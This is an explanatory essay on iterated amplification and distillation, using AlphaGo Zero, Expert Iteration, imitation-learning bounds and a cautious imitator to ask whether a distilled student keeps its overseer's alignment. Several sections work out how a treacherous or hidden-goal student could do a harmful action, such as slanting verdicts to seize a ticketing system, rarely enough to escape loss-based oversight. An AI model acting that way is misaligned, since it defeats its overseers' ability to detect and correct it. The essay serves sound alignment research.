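Since then, AI companies have begun to use models for alignment work, and the premises have become practical questions. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, calls it a very good plan to get as far as possible with current methods and then have the best available model do the research that the hard parts require. But he points out in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that somebody has to align this automated researcher first, which might already require solving some of those hard parts. His concern is about the starting premise, applied to a much more capable model than Christiano had in mind.

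Hubinger also says that the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers hasn't really arrived. People can still review what current models do, and model assistance mainly saves time on long transcripts. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) that alignment is currently "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. If they are right, the good behavior of today's models is weak evidence for the later steps of the induction, where H can no longer check the answers.

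A 2026 Anthropic study tests whether AI agents can do the research needed to train failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) out of models. It uses these failures partly because public benchmarks can measure progress on them, and contrasts them with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as working out how to oversee stronger systems. When a benchmark is trustworthy, people don't have to rely on the overseer's alignment alone, so the induction matters for tasks that lack such a benchmark.

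*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) focuses on those tasks. It warns that AI agents may produce arguments that people can't evaluate, and that agents with the same weights, data and training may make more closely related errors than human researchers would. This gives a concrete cause for the shared bias Armstrong describes, since an official who consults ten copies of one model may get the same mistake from all of them.

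Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, rejects IDA because he doubts that it could produce systems powerful enough to matter. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he still thinks the idea of an AI that does only what its supervisor would approve of may have some merit. But such an AI might consider billions or trillions of plans, far more than a person could inspect, so it needs a learned substitute for the supervisor. He asks what happens when the substitute and the supervisor disagree. The 2018 system had the same weak point because X learned from H′, a model of H, rather than from H directly, so the distillation premise has to hold for both H′ and X.

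### What the induction needs from distillation

Distillation is easier to examine if we assume that amplification works. A reply in the discussion of *Prize for probable problems* describes the task as taking a powerful agent that is already aligned or corrigible and training a faster one that is too. If anyone could train the faster agent without starting from the powerful one, they could skip amplification.

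The induction still holds if the student fails in benign ways, and Christiano expects an imperfect imitation to do so often. But the student must not run a harmful search of its own, including on the questions it will receive as an assistant in the next round, which may differ from the ones it trained on. It must also pass on the full invariant, including the disposition to judge its successors well. A student that only behaves well would be a safe product for one round, but the next overseer would lack trustworthy assistants.

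Christiano named two problems that a solution would have to overcome. One is informed oversight, which requires the overseer to tell when the student has chosen an action for its harmful consequences. To do this, the overseer needs to be smarter than the student and have some insight into its internal workings, perhaps by sharing part of its network. The other is reliability, which requires finding the situations in which the student would behave badly, or showing that there are none. He considered both hard, and said that if he were convinced either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. The smarter overseer would itself come from amplification, so if the amplification premise fails, informed oversight has no suitable overseer and the distillation premise is in doubt too.

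## Tree search distilled into a policy network in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, is a famous precedent for repeated distillation. The program learned Go from random play, without any human games. A slow search chose its moves, a neural network learned to predict what the search would choose, and the improved network then guided the next search. The day after the announcement, Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) called the program "a nice proof-of-concept of a promising alignment strategy."

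AlphaGo Zero shows that skill can be preserved through repeated distillation. Whether it is also evidence about alignment depends on what kept the network's training from going wrong, which in Go was largely the win-or-loss result of each game.

### How the search and the network train each other

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network *f* with weights θ that takes a board position *s* and returns two outputs, (p, v) = f_θ(s). The output p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. The output v, between −1 and +1, forecasts the result for the player about to move, with +1 meaning a certain win.

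One call to the network is fast, but the move with the highest probability is often not the best one. So before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores possible continuations one simulation at a time. For every move *a* in a position, the search stores three numbers. N(a) counts how often it has tried the move, Q(a) is the average forecast for the positions it reached that way, and P(a) is the network's probability for the move. Each simulation starts from the current position and keeps taking the move with the highest value of

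Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)),

where N is the total number of tries in that position and c is a constant. The Q term draws the search toward moves that have turned out well so far. The other term is large for moves that the network rates as likely, and it shrinks as the search tries them. When a simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, it stops there. The network evaluates the new position once, and the program updates N and Q for every move along the path. A search of 1,600 simulations takes about 0.4 seconds and usually finds much stronger moves than the network's first guess.

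The program plays whole games against itself this way. For each position it stores *s*, the search probabilities π and the result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. In the simplest setting, π is each move's share of the visits, N(a)/N. Training then changes θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + k‖θ‖².

The squared error penalizes a wrong forecast of the winner. The sum is the cross-entropy between π and p, which is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's, so minimizing it distills the search into the network. The last term, weight decay with factor k = 0.0001, discourages large weights to keep the network from overfitting its training games.

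In its first training run, which lasted three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied almost the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go under the name AlphaZero. The loss is the same, except that *z* can be 0 for a draw. Against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the other 72. It examined about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, but compensated by using its network to focus on promising lines.

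### A position with three moves

As an invented example, suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and forecasts v = 0.1. The program runs 100 simulations with c = 1. The positions after A are worth 0.1 on average, those after B 0.4, and those after C −0.2. If these averages stay fixed, the selection rule produces 17 visits to A, 82 to B and 1 to C.

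Under this rule, move A scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 10/18 = 0.433, move B scores 0.4 + 0.3 × 10/83 = 0.436, and move C scores −0.2 + 0.1 × 10/2 = 0.3. The next simulation therefore goes to B. A is close behind because the network gave it a high prior probability and the search has tried it much less often than B.

The training target is π = (0.17, 0.82, 0.01). The cross-entropy is 1.10 with the network's current probabilities and would fall to 0.51 if they matched π exactly. One call to the network would then give B the highest probability, a result that previously took 100 simulations.

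The value output v is trained toward the final result of the game, not toward the search's estimate of the position. Averaged over its visits, the search estimates the position at 0.34, well above the network's 0.1. If the player wins, the value error is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and if the player loses, it is (−1 − 0.1)² = 1.21. So if the search was too optimistic about B, v isn't trained to match its overestimate.

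### Why visit counts work as a target

DeepMind's researchers designed the selection rule by hand, and it took until 2020 for someone to explain what its visit counts compute. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that they approximate the solution to a neat problem. Among all probability distributions *y* over the moves, find the one that maximizes

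Σₐ Q(a) yₐ − λ · KL(p, y), with λ = c√N / (m + N),

where *m* is the number of legal moves. KL(p, y) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σₐ pₐ log(pₐ/yₐ), which measures how far *y* has moved from the network's own probabilities. The first part rewards good moves and the second keeps the answer close to what the network already does. In the example, λ is 10/103, or about 0.097, and the exact solution gives A, B and C about 17, 81 and 2 percent, nearly the same as the visit shares.

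The factor λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so a short search returns something close to the student's current policy, and a longer one can depart from it further. A short search therefore gives the student a target that it can reach from its current policy, but it also misses good moves to which the student gives very low probability. AlphaGo Zero addresses this by mixing random noise into the network's probabilities at the root of the tree, so that the search may try any move.

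Very short searches also produce crude training targets. With five simulations and the same averages, the visit counts are 2, 3 and 0, so training pushes the probability of C toward zero even though the search never visited it. The exact solution would give C about 4 percent. Grill and colleagues compared the two targets on the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, using a scaled-down version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of its environment. At five simulations per move, most of the improvement came from training on the exact solution instead of the visit counts. At 50, switching the training target made no noticeable difference.

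All of this depends on the value estimates that the search averages. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that the search improves the policy as long as those estimates are accurate enough. With a bad value network, the search still efficiently finds positions that the network rates highly, but those positions may not be good.

### Expert Iteration on a Hex board

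Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed nearly the same algorithm, Expert Iteration, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They call the slow player the "expert" and the network that imitates it the "apprentice." In each round, the apprentice plays games against itself, and the expert chooses moves in positions from those games. A new apprentice learns those choices and then guides the expert's search.

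The game was Hex on a 9 × 9 board, where each player tries to connect two opposite edges with a chain of stones. The first expert was a tree search with 10,000 simulations per move and no neural network. It judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. After training on 400,000 of the expert's positions, the apprentice, a network that answers in one pass, had caught up with the search and won 87 of 162 games against it.

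Guided by this network, the expert then won 97 percent of its games against the plain search, while doubling the length of the plain search gives a win rate of only 56 percent. The amplification step gained far more than the distillation step lost, if it lost anything. In later rounds, with networks that also estimated values, apprentices comfortably beat the experts of earlier rounds.

The Hex experiments also show why the rate of agreement with a teacher is a poor measure of a student. Anthony and colleagues trained one apprentice on only the expert's chosen move and another on the share of search visits each move received. The first failed to predict the expert's move 47.0 percent of the time and the second 47.7 percent, yet the second was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win about 57 percent of games between them. When the expert's search found two moves almost equally good, training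 on visit shares penalized the apprentice only slightly for picking the wrong one. The apprentice could therefore give up accuracy where the choice hardly mattered and gain it where the choice was important.

### What the network keeps without the search

For Go, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured the bare network separately. It played the move with the highest probability and never looked ahead. In their tournament, which gave the other programs 5 seconds per move, the ratings were:

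| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Removing the search lowers the rating by 2,130 Elo points. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, and the usual formula would give the bare network about one win in 200,000 games against the full program. That figure is an extrapolation far beyond any match anyone would play, but the gap is clearly very large.

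Some of the gap arises because AlphaGo Zero searched for 5 seconds per move in the tournament, while the searches that produced its training targets took about 0.4 seconds. The player rated 5,185 was therefore stronger than the teacher whose moves the network had learned. Even without search, the network was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 graphics processors, so the network should win between three and four games in ten against that program.

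In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a 270-million-parameter network to play chess without search, using ten million games in which Stockfish had scored the possible moves. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, and it outplayed AlphaZero's networks when they also played without search. Ratings on Lichess and in DeepMind's Go tournament are on different scales, so we can't use them to tell which network lost more strength. This was also a single distillation from a fixed teacher, with no loop in which the student made the next teacher stronger.

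The gap between the bare network and the network with search matters more for alignment than for Go. DeepMind never had to use the bare network alone in a match, because a Go program has time to search before every move. In Christiano's scheme, people would use the fast policy itself. If the Go numbers carried over, that policy would be far weaker than its overseer, and people would have to hope that its mistakes were benign.

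### The same loop in Christiano's terms

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* matches the parts of the two systems. The network is the weak policy A, the search is the amplification, and training p on the search's choices is the distillation. As A improves, the search gets stronger, so A chases a moving target. The transit office from earlier fits the same pattern:

| Transit office | AlphaGo Zero |
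|---|---|
| An assistant answers a question in one pass | The network returns p and v for a position |
| The official consults assistants about subquestions | The search consults the network about later positions |
| A model learns the office's final answers | The network learns the search's visit shares |
| Nothing | The network learns who won the game |

Christiano writes that, more precisely, A is the pair (p, v) and the amplification is MCTS plus "using a rollout to see who wins," a detail that caused some confusion. In Go programming, a rollout is a fast game, often with random moves, that a program plays from the position it is examining to guess the winner. AlphaGo Fan, AlphaGo Lee and the Hex experts used rollouts inside their searches, but AlphaGo Zero didn't. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), the announcement on DeepMind's website, lists this among the differences from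 earlier versions.

Reading "rollout" as the complete game that the program plays against itself, which does end with a winner, doesn't make the sentence correct. That game supplies the training target for v, so it belongs to the learning step, while Christiano puts the rollout in the amplification. The mistake doesn't damage his main comparison, but it obscures where the rules of Go enter the loop. In AlphaGo Fan, rollouts brought results scored by the rules into the search for every move. AlphaGo Zero's search relies almost entirely on the network's predictions and uses the rules to score a result only in the few simulations that reach the end of a game. Most of the outside information comes later, from the result of the finished game.

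### What the winner corrects

Suppose that B, in the three-move position, is actually a blunder and the network overrates the positions that follow it. The search spends 82 of its 100 simulations on B, and training then raises the probability of B from 30 percent toward 82, so amplifying and distilling at first makes the mistake worse.

But the program also plays B in its games, and it loses most of them. Those losses lower v for the positions after B, so the next search shifts visits from B to A, and the network learns to play A. If the program had instead trained v on the search's own estimate of 0.34, it would have reinforced the error. Only a simulation deep enough to reach the end of a game, or at least a position that the network evaluated correctly, could have contradicted it.

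A Go rating combines a player's aim and skill, which can vary separately. A beginner who wants to win but plays badly has the right aim and little skill. Suppose AlphaGo Zero's search instead used a value network that rated positions by how many of the player's stones were in the corners. It would pursue the wrong aim with great skill, filling the corners and losing the game. In AlphaGo Zero's training, the game results improve both aim and skill at once, because a more accurate forecast of the winner also gives the search a better target.

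The distillation step then loses a little of both, since the network only approximates the search. The loop still makes progress because the next search and the next games add more than the last distillation lost. An overseer in Christiano's scheme would have to do the same for its students. The transit official might restore some of what a student lost when she combines its answers in the next round, but she can only correct the faults she notices, whereas a lost game lowers v even if no one understands why the program lost.

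In AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind also used game results as a gate between rounds of training. A new network replaced the current best one only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 games, a test that a network of equal strength would pass by chance about 2 percent of the time. AlphaZero drops the gate and trains one network continuously, and Anthony and colleagues found no need for a gate in Hex. Both systems still train the value network on game outcomes, which suggests that this feedback, and not the gate, mainly keeps training on course.

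Even in Go, DeepMind saved computation by having the program resign games when its own estimates fell below a threshold. Those games counted as losses based on the model's estimates, not on a finished game. To check those estimates, the program ignored the threshold in 10 percent of games and played to the end. It then adjusted the threshold so that fewer than 5 percent of resignations were in games it could have won. The same kind of audit could help an overseer whose verdicts take a lot of work to verify, as long as someone can eventually verify some of them. If a transit system takes ten years to evaluate, the audit would finish too late to help train the next student.

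An external objective corrects the network only on positions that occur in its training games, and opponents have since beaten strong Go programs with unusual play.

### A Go network with nobody keeping score

In his critique published by MIRI, Yudkowsky attributes AlphaGo's alignment to its "crisp formal loss function," the exact measure of success at the end of the search. He then imagines a Go player without one, a recurrent network (one that feeds its internal state back into itself) that at first plays somewhat better moves when it runs for longer.

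A naive amplifier would train a second network to directly produce the state that a recurrent Go network reaches after 100 iterations. It would then run the recurrent network from that state for another 200 iterations and train the second network to produce the new result. The argument is that the amplified network will be trying to win at Go because the original network was.

Yudkowsky supposes that the network eventually stops improving, and that further iterations only make its judgments converge or drift. The procedure never checks those judgments against actual games, so training copies whatever the network ends up with. Every distillation might still match its teacher perfectly.

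Yudkowsky concludes that amplification works only if the thing it amplifies could already become very smart in the limit. In a comment on the example, Christiano agrees that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He doesn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects people, even with only a short time each, to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions that matter. They disagree about whether human judgment, given more time and more helpers, behaves like a tree search or like the recurrent network. In Go, one could test this by having the player that thinks longer play the one that thinks for less time. An office comparing transit plans has no such test, and its officials couldn't tell from their own confidence whether their judgment had improved or drifted.

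Christiano concedes part of this. In the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a reader argued that tree search works as amplification because the program can evaluate future positions and because eventually someone wins, which keeps p from losing touch with reality. Christiano answered that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. He said this partly motivated the 2018 experiments.

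Another reader asked whether amplification is also grounded, since the overseer at the bottom of the tree has to answer without assistants. The response was that this is true when the system generates training data, but that a simulated game of Go provides more grounding because someone wins even if both players move at random. Self-play games and the older programs' rollouts do produce a winner, but most simulations in AlphaGo Zero's search stop before anyone has won.

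Training on the toy tasks of 2018 stayed stable without an outside check on the final answers, which gives some support to the idea that ground truth for the simplest subquestions can be enough. But the overseer in those tasks combined answers correctly by design. An incorrect way of combining them would have passed through training unchecked, much as the recurrent network's evaluations do.

### What the Go programs leave unsolved

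Christiano writes that using MCTS to achieve a simple goal in the real world wouldn't preserve alignment. A commenter's reason was that strong maximization brings out any flaw in the goal. Christiano instead proposes letting a policy that already "wants" to be aligned think for longer, in the hope that this makes it both smarter and better aligned. Go provides no evidence for that hope, because the rules of the game supplied the goal in every round and nothing like an intention had to be preserved.

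AlphaGo Zero's network can only output move probabilities and a forecast of the winner, so the worst it can do is lose. This made distillation easier, because its designers could use whichever training method produced the strongest player. A general assistant can go wrong in many more ways, and a commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* pointed out that an arbitrary supervised learning step isn't safe for such a system. He thought making this step safe was probably the hardest challenge in the approach.

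The same commenter doubted that a safe version could keep up with an unrestricted one. He imagined OpenAI building a generally capable agent as fast as possible, then building an aligned one by iterated amplification under the same conditions. He gave a 5 percent chance that the aligned agent would take at most twice as long, and a 60 percent chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long. He also quoted a 2017 post in which Christiano put the chance that his basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art agents at "perhaps as high as 50%."

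## How close an imitation must be to keep the overseer's safety

The Go network could be an inexact copy of its search because the worst it could do was lose a game. A fast policy that negotiates contracts for a city could do much more damage, so it matters how close the copy has to be. In the critique MIRI published, Yudkowsky asked how quickly an imitation loses a person's good properties, including those nobody thought to test, as it becomes less exact.

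The untested properties matter because of what he calls the X-and-only-X problem. Suppose you want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. You can test whether a program solves the cube by running it, and you can train a model to write programs that pass this test. But a program could pass while also secretly using the computer's memory chips to send out cell phone signals. Checking that a program does nothing else is much harder than checking that it solves the cube. If you would trust a programmer not to add hidden behavior like this, you could trust an exact copy of that programmer too.

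Yudkowsky thinks we would still have a pretty good guarantee against hidden transmitters if we knew that a copy's only difference from Paul Christiano was being five IQ points dumber. He thinks we lose that guarantee if the copy only has to pass a Turing test, because it could then have any harmful property that humans can't detect. He also expects the guarantee to fail quickly if the copy's outputs are only numerically close to the original's and a clever adversary chooses the small differences.

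Christiano agrees that perfect imitation would avoid the problem, but he finds it implausible and doesn't rely on it. He expects imitations that "mess up all over the place," and wants to train them so that their errors, even if they make the model much less capable, don't break its alignment. A good imitation score doesn't show what kind of errors remain, so he hopes to achieve this through informed oversight and reliability, the two hard problems he had already named.

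### What a small training loss leaves room for

A student that learns by imitation usually trains on the log loss, which for each question is −ln of the probability the student gave to the overseer's actual answer. Even a perfect student has some loss if the overseer's answers vary. The average excess above that minimum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(P, Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)), measured in nats, where P is the distribution of the overseer's answers and Q is the student's. The analysis of tree search uses the same measure.

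Suppose the overseer never does E, such as slanting a verdict to gain control of the ticketing system, but the student does E with probability *p* and otherwise answers exactly as the overseer would. The student then gives each of the overseer's possible answers with 1 − *p* times the overseer's probability, so its excess loss is −ln(1 − *p*), or about *p* when *p* is small. A student with an excess loss of 0.001 nats could therefore do E in about one answer in a thousand.

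That is also the most it could do, because an excess loss of D nats limits the probability of E to at most 1 − e^(−D). This guarantee is useful when D is tiny, but D is the excess loss on a whole answer, and answers can be long. If the excess is 0.01 nats per token and a report has 500 tokens, D is 5 and the limit on E is 99.3 percent. Most of those 5 nats probably come from harmless differences in wording, but the trainers can't tell that from the loss. They usually can't measure the excess exactly either, because they would have to know how much the overseer's own answers vary.

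The loss is also an average over questions, so if one kind of question makes up a fraction *q* of the training data, the excess loss on it can be up to 1/q times the average. Suppose ferry plans make up one question in 10,000 and the average excess is 0.001 nats. If all of that excess came from ferry plans, at 10 nats each, the student could do E on 99.995 percent of them while matching the overseer perfectly on every bus and tram plan. The loss doesn't limit what the student does on a kind of question that never occurs in training.

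These are worst cases that ordinary incompetence is unlikely to produce. A student that is merely bad at ferries will make scattered mistakes rather than the same harmful choice every time. But the calculation shows that unless testers deliberately search for rare kinds of question, a low loss can't rule out a student that misbehaves only on those.

### Fourteen million days of human work

Yudkowsky did a similar calculation for a scheme that, as he understood it, Christiano had described to him. Developers would train a million predictors, diverse enough that at least one simply tries to predict people faithfully. When the predictors disagreed enough, the developers would ask a real person and drop the predictors that had predicted badly.

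He imagines an office whose workers exchange a quadrillion messages, of which a billion are worth attacking. For each of those billion, a dishonest predictor gives a harmful substitute a probability of one in a million, so about 1,000 harmful messages would get through. To make room for them, the predictor has to lower the probability of everything the real person might write by one part in a million. Each real message therefore multiplies the predictor's odds by 0.999999, and a million messages reduce them by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. This is the earlier result with p = 10⁻⁶.

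Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against the predictor takes about seven million samples, since e⁷ is about 1,100. Yudkowsky doubled this to 14 million because, among a million predictors, some could get ahead by luck with lopsided bets. Each sample was a person thinking for a day, so 14 million samples come to about 38,000 years. He suspected but was not sure that developers would need that many samples for every bad predictor.

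Christiano's best guess was that a constant number of samples per bad predictor would be enough under plausible assumptions. He called this a tricky math problem, though not a very scary one compared with the others, and did not give a solution. He agreed that a scheme a million times slower would be hopeless, and thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost totally doomed. He had also become pessimistic about representing many predictors implicitly inside one model, partly because even a million predictors might not be enough.

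The sample count is so high because the dishonest predictor sends the harmful substitute with only a small probability in each of many messages. If it always sent the substitute in a few messages, checking any one of them once would expose it, but the developers would have to know which messages to check.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that the scheme has to survive imperfect copying more than once. He calls a copy with an acceptable degree of imperfection D a D-imitation, and a copy of an amplified system made of such copies a DD-imitation. He would become interested in the scheme if he believed, among other things, that both kinds of copy reliably keep the goodness of the people they imitate, that the scheme would run only perhaps 20 times slower than an unsafe system, and that it would need about 100 trustworthy people instead of millions.

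### Scoring the student's own answers

E adds little to the log loss because the overseer never does it, so it never appears in the training data. The student loses only the probability it should have given to other answers. Swapping the two distributions gives KL(Q, P) = Σ Q(y) ln(Q(y)/P(y)), which averages over the student's answers instead. If the overseer gives E a probability of exactly zero, this divergence is infinite for any student that gives E a nonzero probability.

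Real models give almost everything some probability, so suppose the overseer does E one time in a billion. The table compares a student that does E one time in a thousand with a student that omits a useful warning that the overseer adds to one answer in a thousand.

| Measure | Student does E | Student drops the warning |
|---|---|---|
| KL(overseer, student) | 0.001 nats | infinite |
| KL(student, overseer) | 0.013 nats | 0.001 nats |

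The second measure is thirteen times as sensitive to E. At 0.001 nats, it allows E in about one answer in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000. That is an improvement, but the second measure barely changes when the student drops a rare precaution.

*On-policy distillation* uses the student's own answers in this way. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes the probability it gives each token, and training moves the student toward tokens the teacher rates as likely. But training can only penalize what the student writes. If the student does E in one answer in a million and training samples 100,000 answers, there is about a 90 percent chance that E never occurs in the sample.

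The teacher also has to supply probabilities. A single language model can do this for any text, but the transit official can't say how likely she and her assistants would have been to write a particular 500-token verdict, though she could write her own or rate the student's. Even for a language model, the probability of a final answer is hard to compute if the model reasons at length first, because many different chains of reasoning could lead to that answer.

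A fast model of the overseer, like H′ in the 2018 experiments, could supply probabilities in the overseer's place. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and colleagues, explains why staying close to such a model is risky. In unfamiliar settings, a Bayesian model of a trusted policy gives some probability to actions that the policy wouldn't take, because there is no evidence against them. If the model gives a harmful action a probability of one in 10,000, a student that always takes this action has a KL divergence from the model of only ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats. If the student is also trained on a reward, the reward for the action may outweigh the penalty for this divergence.

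### Mistakes that lead to further mistakes

So far each answer has stood alone. Now suppose the student handles a 100-email negotiation with a builder. It learned from transcripts of the overseer's negotiations, and in situations like those it makes a mistake in one email out of 1,000. If it makes a strange concession in the third email, the builder's reply puts the student in a situation the overseer never got into, and the student may do much worse from then on.

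Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the student's shortfall can grow with the square of the task's length. If the student has an error rate of ε in the situations the overseer encounters, and each step costs at most 1, the extra cost over T steps is at most T²ε. For a task of 100 emails, with one email per step and ε = 0.001, the limit is 10, equivalent to failing on one tenth of the emails. If the mistakes simply added up, the limit would be Tε = 0.1.

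A student can reach the higher figure. Suppose its first email is bad 10 percent of the time, and when that happens the other 99 are bad too. Otherwise it makes no mistakes. Its average error on the overseer's situations is 0.1/100 = 0.001, and its expected number of bad emails is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the first mistake is instead equally likely at every step and ruins the rest of the negotiation, the expected number is about 4.9.

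To avoid this, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a student on the teacher's own runs.
2. Let the student act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of them.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new student, and repeat.

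The student then learns what to do after its own mistakes. If it has an error rate of ε in the situations it gets into itself, the extra damage is at most uTε, where *u* is the most damage one mistake can do if the teacher takes over right afterward. If the teacher can repair almost any mistake, *u* is about 1 and the limit in our example is 0.1. If a mistake does ten emails' worth of damage, *u* is 10 and the limit is 1. If a mistake ruins everything, as signing a contract might, *u* is 100 and the limit is 10 again, so DAgger gives no improvement. The formal guarantee for DAgger also adds a constant to the total damage, so 0.1 is an idealized figure.

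Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a human teacher and on *Super Mario Bros.*, where the teacher was a near-optimal planner that the student learned to replace. The Hex program similarly used search to choose moves in positions from the apprentice's games. With an amplified overseer, the developers would have to run the whole slow system on situations that arise only when the student acts. This adds work during training but doesn't slow the finished student.

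Later theoretical work found that plain copying need not get worse as tasks get longer. The T² result assumes that the per-step error rate ε stays fixed, but a longer demonstration also contains more training data. If the student uses one network for every step and trains on the log loss, the same number of complete demonstrations can be enough for a task of any length. Suppose that, after training on a given number of transcripts, the student departs from the overseer in one negotiation out of ten. Its error rate per email is then 0.001 if each negotiation has 100 emails and 0.0005 if each has 200. Either way, at most about a tenth of the work is at risk. In experiments that included Atari games, the student's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

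The revision fits text better than physical movement. The student can match text exactly because it is made of separate tokens, but a steering angle is always slightly off. If each step doubles the deviation, a car one millimeter off course will be about a meter off after ten steps.

A student can have a good total score and still be able to do something unacceptable. The excess log losses of the steps add up over a whole negotiation. At 0.001 nats per email, 100 emails give 0.1 nats, so the student could do something the overseer never does in up to 9.5 percent of negotiations. More data can reduce this figure, but not if the student lacks information that the overseer had.

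### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

The bounds on copying and on DAgger assume that the learner can start over after each attempt and that the loss from a mistake has a known maximum. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) drop both assumptions. They point out that an increase in the chance of disaster from one in a billion to 1 percent is much more alarming than an increase from 1 to 2 percent, though the two increases are nearly the same size. They therefore try to guarantee that anything very unlikely under the teacher stays unlikely under the student.

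Their imitator never stops learning. It keeps a large set of models of the teacher, each with a weight for how well it has predicted the teacher so far, and it takes seriously every model whose weight isn't negligible compared with the better ones. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives. Because the models disagree, the lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the teacher to choose. In this invented example, it is considering three models of the transit official:

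| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Ask for more data | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Sign the contract now | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest values add up to 0.90, so the imitator asks the official 10 percent of the time. If model 1 is correct, the imitator approves the plan 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 67 percent of the time and asks for more data the other 33 percent. It never signs, even though one of its models gives some probability to the official signing.

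As long as the true model of the teacher is among those the imitator considers, an imitator that has probability θ of asking the teacher takes any action at most 1 + θ times as often as the teacher does. It therefore never does anything the teacher never does. Over a long run the factors 1 + θ multiply, so the guarantee also requires the imitator to ask less and less often, which Cohen and colleagues prove it does. They also bound the divergence between the imitator and the teacher, measured in the direction that is infinite when the imitator does something the teacher never would.

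The experiment used a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations stop matching their taste. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent. In 20 runs of about 12,300 requests each, it asked the agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

The theorem itself guarantees far less than this. If the half million models start with equal weight, the chance that the true model is dropped from consideration is at most about one in 190 million. That bound is excellent, but the bound on how often the imitator asks the teacher is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, far more than the 32,768 steps in the run. Cohen and colleagues suspect that better bounds are possible. They say the main weaknesses are that the set of models has to include the teacher exactly and that designers have to estimate the true model's starting weight.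 The first condition is implausible when the teacher is an office of human officials and AI assistants.

### How often it would have to ask

Michael Cohen announced the result on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). He presented it as a bound on what a model with its own goals could achieve from inside the imitator, and as a starting point for eliminating such models in practice.

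Christiano replied with a hard case in which there are N models, one of them correct, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one decision, all the wrong models propose the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong model objects to the correct action and the rest agree with it. The imitator sees the same split every time, N − 1 models against one, so it has to ask on all N decisions. The number of questions grows as one over the correct model's starting weight. Christiano thought that weight was probably less than 2 to the power −10¹⁴, which would make the number of questions absurdly large.

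Cohen agreed that his bound was no better than this, but thought the case was preposterous as a description of the real world. Most wrong models would make ordinary mistakes early on, and each observation would eliminate a large share of them. That would leave the ratio between the weight of the treacherous models, which predict well until stopping is to their advantage, and the weight of the correct one.

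Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, sketched a scheme based on this ratio that needs fewer questions. Suppose there are two possible actions and the treacherous models have a total weight of at most M. The imitator acts only if no remaining model disagrees, or if the models on one side outweigh those on the other by more than M, since the treacherous models then can't have decided the outcome. Otherwise it asks the overseer. With a weight of *w* on the correct model, this takes roughly log(1/M) + M/w questions. If M is 0.01 and *w* is 0.0001, that is about a hundred questions.

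Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for deterministic humans, but he gave a significant probability to M/w being 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more. If a model takes a trillion bits to describe, it wouldn't surprise him if the correct model needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. Cohen expected the opposite, since a treacherous model has to work out the truth and also decide when to betray it. Christiano answered that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate and run a long one.

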